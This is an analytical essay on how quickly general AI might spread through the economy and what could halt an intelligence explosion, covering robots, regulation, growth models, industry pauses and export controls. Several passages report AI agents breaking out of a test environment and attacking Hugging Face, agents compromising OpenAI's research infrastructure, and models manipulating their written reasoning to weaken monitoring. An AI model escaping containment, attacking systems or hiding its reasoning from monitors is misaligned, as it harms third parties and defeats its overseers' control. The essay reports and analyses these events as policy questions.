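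The comparison may also exaggerate how long AI will take to spread. A company can start using a better model the day it comes out, without constructing a new building, and general AI could help redesign the company's procedures. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that the arrival of general AI would resemble an influx of skilled workers more than the spread of trains or cars. People already know how to brief a new colleague who works remotely. Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did.

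This is a strong reply, because an electric motor couldn't learn the job by reading the company's files. But new employees also need access to systems, someone to explain the unwritten rules, and managers willing to give them responsibility. A firm that hires a hundred people a year has procedures for providing these, but it would have to invent new ones if it could suddenly add ten thousand AI workers.

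New firms could avoid much of the difficulty by building their procedures around AI from the start. Anthropic argues that a firm whose employees each direct a team of agents can increasingly match one with ten times the staff. If such firms charged much less, established ones would lose customers to them and wouldn't have decades to adapt. This could happen quickly in software or translation, where customers can easily change supplier, but would take much longer in hospitals, railways and government departments.

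### Robots and driverless cars

Much of the world's work involves moving, making, repairing or looking after physical things. Binder argues that general AI would soon be able to do this work, because industrial robot arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones and mainly lacked a mind to guide them. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an AI with similar abilities should be able to do it too.

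The cost doesn't look prohibitive either. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. In Binder's example, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it does $30,000 worth of work in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. His calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the computing power to control the robot, but even if these multiplied the cost several times, the robot would still pay for itself within a year.

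Today's robots are not reliable enough for most of this work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts a day would leave someone with 40 failures to deal with. Better AI might solve this problem, but factories would still have to build the robots. Binder expects production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years of general AI. Unless production kept growing after that, it would take decades to build one robot for each of the world's more than three billion workers.

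Driverless cars show that a machine can spread slowly even after it works. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded city by city. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that its cars now give more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

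Waymo can copy its driving software to another city at almost no cost, but it also needs cars, depots, chargers, cleaners, local testing and, in some states, permits there. Regulators can also withdraw permission they have already given. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a closed construction zone, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Because the cars share their software, a fault in one is likely to be in all of them, so regulators and companies have good reason to stop a whole fleet at once.

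General AI would remove some of these obstacles. It could adapt to a new city with less testing and perhaps handle a construction zone as well as a careful human driver. But people need years of experience with a machine that can hurt someone before they trust it, unless they come to accept evidence from simulations or from other places.

### Permission

The law may bar an AI system from doing a job it is capable of. In most countries only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs or represent clients in court, and a qualified engineer has to approve the plans for a large building. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may keep doing work that could be automated, because of regulation or because the technology spreads slowly.

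A rule that requires human approval also limits how much AI can contribute. If a consultation takes a doctor fifteen minutes, and the law lets AI conduct it provided that a doctor spends three minutes approving the result, each doctor can handle at most five times as many patients, however much AI is available. That limit would rise only if doctors spent less time on each case, which would defeat the purpose of the rule, or if the legislature let AI handle some cases alone.

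Uncertainty about liability can slow deployment even where the law allows it. If an AI accountant makes an expensive mistake, the client may blame the accounting firm, the company that sold the software or the developer of the model. Until courts or contracts settle who pays, insurers can't easily price the risk, and a cautious firm will have a person check and sign all of the AI's work.

Meeting safety rules can take up most of the time needed to bring a product to the public. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. Instant discovery would shorten the process from twelve years to eight, and each new drug would still have to go through trials, however many were discovered. Kapoor and colleagues use clinical trials as an example, but they think the discussion too often ends there. They ask what it would take to replace some tests on people with computer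 simulations, and how regulators could work faster without approving dangerous drugs.

They also object to using such rules to protect existing jobs and professions. Bans on AI legal advice, for instance, may leave someone who can't afford a lawyer with no advice.

Binder thinks attempts to keep general AI out will eventually fail because rules differ between places. If one American state bans robots, he argues, factories will move to another, and a country that refuses robots will fall behind those that allow them. His argument is persuasive for goods that firms can make anywhere and ship, but less so for hospitals, schools, courts and builders, which have to follow the rules of the place they serve.

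### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so slow progress on a few tasks can hold back an entire economy. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose a factory needs 20 different tasks for every product it makes, and 20 workers do one task each. AI then takes over 17 of the tasks and can do them in any quantity at almost no cost. If the other three workers still do only their own tasks at the old speed, the factory saves 85 per cent of its labour but can't make any more products than before. If the 17 displaced workers learn the remaining three tasks, output can rise to 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7, times its old level.

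The table gives both cases and a third in which the automated tasks can partly make up for the others. The middle column uses the standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, the value in Jones's model, which allows only a little substitution. The calculation assumes that only the tasks people still do limit output.

| Tasks AI has taken over, out of 20 | Output if no one changes jobs | Output with slight substitution, and no one changes jobs | Output if displaced workers take on the remaining tasks |
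|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 17 | 1 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 19 | 1 | 2.1 | 20 |
| 20 | No limit from labour | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

In every column, the last task matters far more than the first ten. Jones concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones expects AI to keep improving rapidly and thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), but he expects the tasks AI has not yet automated to delay its effect on growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this delay in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using data on past automation in the United States. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarises their results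 as output that is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, describes the result as explosive growth with a 75-year delay.

These forecasts depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that Jones uses a rate of about 2 per cent a year, based on a century of data. At that rate, half of the tasks people do today would still need people after 34 years. Bayesian Investor replies that AI may be much more general than earlier machines, and that the difficulty of substituting one task for another stops mattering once AI can also do the weak links.

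The reply is good if general AI exists. For the past century, engineers have had to invent a separate machine or program for each kind of task, and that history is weak evidence about a system that can already do nearly all intellectual work. The remaining weak links would be physical work, legal permission, checking, and jobs that customers want a person to do. Jones's argument still applies to those, but his estimate of how long they will last may not. Someone who expects general AI in 2030 and a growth explosion in 2100 therefore has to explain what would keep people doing the other tasks for seventy years.

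### The industrial explosion

AI could end the shortage of workers by building robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought argues that AI might first direct people doing physical work, telling them what to do next and how to do it well, and that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Factories run entirely by AI and robots would follow, and these could make the parts for more factories and robots.

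Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, steel requires ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery requires steel. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace human workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together, using a method that John von Neumann invented. He finds that output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

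Growth at these rates would require no new technology. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building twice as many factories would be pointless without twice as many people to work in them. If factories could also make their own workers, owners could reinvest almost everything. Binder calculates that output would double every 20 months even if they reinvested only half. After ten years it would be 64 times as large, compared with about 1,000 times if it doubled every year.

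The robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so more expensive minerals wouldn't slow growth much either. Cheap oil would run out, and if the economy also stopped burning other fossil fuels, its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

The boom would start slowly because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. Prices of physical goods rise at first because investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories may even hire more people for a while.

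His answer to the weak-link argument matches the last column of the table. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned that task too. But displaced office workers can't all become electricians within a few years. The tables also cover industries whose supply chains already work, so they leave out the time needed to find suppliers, fix early faults and train the first operators of a new kind of factory.

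Binder accepts that slow adoption and regulation would delay the explosion, but calls a few years' delay a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when general AI will arrive. That is reasonable for a forecast of the world in 2070, but such a delay would largely determine whether general AI does much of the world's work within five years of its invention. His calculation shows, surprisingly and importantly, that materials and energy wouldn't rule out very fast growth, but it can't be used to predict how soon people would let that growth begin.

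### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect human and organisational change to set the pace of deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that a "normal" technology can transform society in unpredictable ways, but that it does so through many separate decisions by people and institutions, which take time. In their original essay, they argue that where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind what researchers have shown it can do.

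The strongest argument for expecting slow deployment is that greater intelligence doesn't remove the causes of delay. A hospital takes years to adopt a new system partly because it has to see what happens to patients, and smarter software doesn't make patients recover faster. Voters and courts need time to decide who should be responsible for an AI's mistakes. People also have to be willing to hand over control, and they may have good reasons to refuse even a very capable system if they can't tell whether it shares their aims. Anyone who says superintelligence would overcome these obstacles has to explain how it would do so without persuading people, which takes time, or overriding them.

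In their November essay with Rishi Bommasani, they also treat institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. Slowing down can give people time to shape a technology, but they don't defend every delay, and they oppose preserving present arrangements for their own sake.

The best evidence for their view is that capabilities have so far risen much faster than use. But no system has yet been able to take over a whole job and learn it as a new employee would. If general AI could do that, waiting would become much riskier, and a firm or government that now postpones a modest saving might act quickly to avoid falling far behind. Institutions can move much faster when they have a strong reason to, though only up to a point. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators approved vaccines within a year of the first reported cases, instead of the usual many years, by running steps in parallel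 and giving the work priority, but they still waited for the trial results.

Deployment would therefore most likely be very uneven. Remote office work where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm could change within a few years of general AI, once there were enough chips. Factories and construction would follow as robots became available. Medicine, law and government could take much longer, even where AI was already better than the people doing the work.

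### Why AI companies can move first

AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, while the executives in Yotzov's survey used it for only an hour and a half a week.

An AI company has few of the difficulties described above. Most of its work is already digital, so it needs no robots. Its engineers can test code in minutes and undo most mistakes. They understand the model's weaknesses because they trained it, and they can change its training when it does something badly. They don't need a licence to write training code. The company can also use a new model before anyone else has it, and its managers have a strong reason to reorganise around it, since falling behind a competitor could ruin the company.

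The company that develops a general AI also owns or rents the chips that run it. When chips are scarce, the company has to choose between selling the use of its best model to customers and keeping it for its own researchers. If general AI made research much faster, an hour of running the model might be worth more to the company than customers would pay. The company might then keep the model for its own research, which would delay its use in the rest of the economy.

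It couldn't do this indefinitely without another source of money, because customers and investors pay for the chips. But it might be able to do it for a year or two, and speeding up AI research alone doesn't depend on hospitals, building sites or courts. The first general AI could therefore spend its early months improving its successor while most people noticed only a somewhat better chatbot. By the time an ordinary firm finished testing that first system, the company might be offering one several generations ahead, and the firm would have to decide whether its tests still applied.

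## Disasters and decisions that could stop it

A company whose AI could design a better successor might never build that successor. A war could destroy its data centres, its investors could lose patience, a government could forbid the work, or its own managers could decide that the risk was too great. Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters" such as these, so they could all be true without an intelligence explosion.

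### Circumstances and motives

Chalmers assumes that anyone able to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are unwillingness to build more intelligent systems and active prevention by those who oppose them. Either kind could occur before general AI, between general AI and AI+, or between AI+ and superintelligence.

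Chalmers could not rule out that a world war or a nanotechnology accident would end technological progress before an intelligence explosion, or that AI systems would cause such a disaster themselves. In the 2012 symposium, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that a catastrophe was predictable. He reasoned that if an intelligence explosion is likely, one has probably happened already, and we are probably living in a simulation created by superintelligent beings. He expected those beings to destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that they would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, collect the statistics at the end, and take precautions to make the unwatched simulations harmless.

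Most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something, often energy. Chalmers expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and thought AI+ systems would probably find new sources too. He thought much the same about money, but admitted that the line between lacking resources and lacking ability is blurry. If a company can't afford the chips for its next model, one could say either that circumstances keep it from using its ability or that it never had the ability.

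Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he gave no separate argument for this. He seems to have reached this view largely by elimination, since he expected resources to suffice and thought only that disasters couldn't be ruled out. Many parties could also choose to stop the process. Most people might turn against general AI as it came closer, governments might use laws, money or armies to prevent it, and AI+ systems might refuse to build successors or stop others from doing so. Still, he thought it far from obvious that any defeater would occur, and he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

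### The arms-race argument

Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, whether the American government might try to prevent general AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because stopping would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race once governments understood the stakes.

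This reasoning assumes that rivals would carry on whatever the United States did. Suppose American officials put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if their own country builds AI+ first and 30 per cent if a rival does. If stopping has no effect on the rival, it triples the risk. But if the rival would also stop with probability *q*, the risk is (1 − *q*) × 30 per cent, which is below 10 per cent when *q* is more than two thirds. If racing made both sides careless and raised the risk from winning to 20 per cent, *q* would only have to exceed one third. The argument is therefore strong against stopping unilaterally but much weaker against an agreement to stop that each side can check.

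### Would one determined machine be enough?

Someone who expects an explosion can answer that most of these refusals wouldn't matter, because one AI+ that greatly values building more intelligent successors is enough to start one. Chalmers grants that this may be right if that system is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to control it and block the path to superintelligence.

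Being first might not be enough either. The system would need a data centre to train its successor, and the owners could switch it off unless it could get round them. Getting round them is no longer far-fetched. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

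Restraint by other AI+ systems is also a weak safeguard, because they would have to stop every attempt to build a successor, and a single failure would be enough to let one through. The party determined to build it could also be a human, since an obedient AI+ with no interest in building anything would still build a successor if its owner told it to.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would watch for attempts to build further AI+ and prevent them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but worried that the nanny would come too late. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so by the time one was ready, somebody would probably have built an ordinary system a level above it. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this problem,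 but a single breakaway group could still defeat the project.

AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them to refuse or because they saw that doing so was against their interests. A more intelligent successor with different aims could threaten its maker as much as it threatened people. Anthropic mentions the related possibility that models in charge of AI development might be wise enough to halt if they could not find a way to keep their successors aligned with human aims.

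Reluctance among AI systems to build their successors is not holding up research now, since agents at Anthropic and OpenAI help develop later models every day. If one model refused, its developer could retrain it or use another, so reluctance would stop the process only if every capable system shared it or people chose to respect it. A system might also lose its reason to refuse once it could pass its own aims on to its successor or, as Good suggested, improve itself instead.

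### Companies that ask to slow down

Some of the clearest calls for restraint come from the companies doing the research. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A coordinated pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Arms-control treaties show that verification is possible, but the inspections and trust behind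 them took decades to build. One company could pause immediately, but in Anthropic's view this would mainly change who was in the lead.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic made the appeal a week after filing confidential papers for a stock-market listing. Critics have long accused the company of using talk of safety to gain an advantage over competitors, which it denies. In February, it dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

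The two positions are consistent, because in both months Anthropic was unwilling to stop alone. But its offer requires nothing of the company until a verification system exists, so the offer is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a real pause.

OpenAI's chief scientist went further that September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make such standards compulsory and have auditors, public agencies or international bodies enforce them. He said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary.

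Yet Pachocki also said that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. This is the West Point argument applied to companies instead of countries.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had already paused some of its work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that runs their code during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success at tasks, for the newest models the company meant to release. Other work resumed case by case under stricter controls. On 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

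The company reported great cost and delay. It now requires automated monitoring of all such training in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for that work.

So a leading company can interrupt its most important training without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI's interruption was brief, and it followed a serious security failure at the company. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the models concerned, less than two months after the shutdown. It is less clear whether OpenAI would stop for longer over a danger that had not yet caused any damage.

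OpenAI's limits on its Astra model provide the best available evidence on whether restrictions slow research or move it elsewhere. On 7 August, early tests suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy, and the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, while that for other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

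OpenAI gave only percentages, but they imply that the other classes started with nearly three times as much computing power as Astra. The table sets Astra's starting amount at 100.

| Computing power for reinforcement learning | Before the restrictions | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves "inside one company that wanted it to work".

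That judgement is a little harsh, because OpenAI was trying to keep a dangerous model out of insecure environments, and moving the work did that. An hour of training on a weaker model probably contributes less than an hour on Astra, so the restrictions may have slowed progress by more than 2 per cent. The figures cover a single week and only part of the company's research, but they do show that chips don't stay idle when a rule covers only one model. Some of the lost work may have been safety work, since most of the Astra runs between 20 July and 6 August were tests of the new protections.

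### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

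Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models, and calls the step unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

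The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it argued that the standard behind this order would halt nearly all new releases if applied to every company.

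The ban lasted less than three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then relaxed the controls on both models, which were available again by 1 July. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

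This is the strongest evidence that active prevention is possible, but the government order only stopped the use of two finished models. It didn't stop Anthropic from training new ones, and it didn't apply to any other developer. A similar order during an intelligence explosion might cut off a company's revenue while its research continued in private. The promise of early testing may matter more in the long run, since it gives officials a chance to object before hundreds of millions of people depend on a model.

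### Cancelled data centres

Most opponents of data centres have local concerns and are not trying to prevent an intelligence explosion, but they could slow one by limiting the supply of computing power. In Chalmers's terms, this limit would be a situational defeater for AI companies.

After sustained local opposition, developers cancelled at least $260 billion worth of American data center projects in the first nine months of 2026, about half of that in the third quarter (Heatmap, 2026, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*). About half of the projects that met such opposition during the year were cancelled. Other estimates are lower, at $68 billion for the second quarter (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*) and $64 billion for the third (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). The third-quarter estimate covers 16 projects,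 up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused permission for seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five.

The $260 billion in cancelled projects isn't directly comparable with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026, because a project's budget may cover several years and a developer that loses one site can look for another. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the cancellations but reports that construction starts are still rising rapidly.

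Even a large permanent loss of computing capacity would delay AI less than one might expect. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity would otherwise grow 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. If opponents blocked a quarter of one year's additions, capacity would grow 2.8-fold that year. At the old rate, it would then take about two more months to reach 3.4 times its starting level. If they blocked a quarter every year, a tenfold increase would take about 27 months instead of 23.

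Opposition would matter much more if developers had nowhere else to build, which is becoming somewhat more plausible. Texas has a moratorium, and some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national one in November. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) describes resistance spreading across Europe and Asia and moving from local councils to courts, regulators and parliaments. But a ban on new buildings wouldn't affect the chips already in use, so it could do little to prevent an intelligence explosion that began in the next year or two.

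### The case for slowing down and the case against

The main reason to slow down is that AI may be improving faster than people's ability to check it. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of current models could compound as models build their successors. A company can also resume work after an unnecessary pause, but people who lose control of a superintelligence may never regain it.

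But if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones could take the lead, as Anthropic concedes. Delay would also postpone benefits that Chalmers thought could include cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty. And if companies stopped building stronger models, they might stop learning how to control them, because safety research has often depended on progress in AI itself. Pachocki cites training on human feedback, which was central to early AI assistants, and monitoring of written reasoning, which became possible only when models learned to reason that way.

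Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the remedy for dangerous AI is more powerful AI. The argument need not be circular if defenders get the better systems first and can trust them. But Pachocki also says there is only a narrow window to make critical computer systems much more secure with the best models already available. That is a reason to use existing models for this quickly, though it doesn't by itself justify training the next ones at full speed.

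Any pause would also have to address the growing supply of chips. If companies trained no stronger models for a year while computing capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, progress could jump when they resumed. OpenAI concluded from its experience in August that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what restricted computing power should be used for. Companies could use it for monitoring and alignment research, for example. But a chip that runs safety experiments one week can train a stronger model the next, so inspectors would need to know what each chip was doing as well as how many there were.
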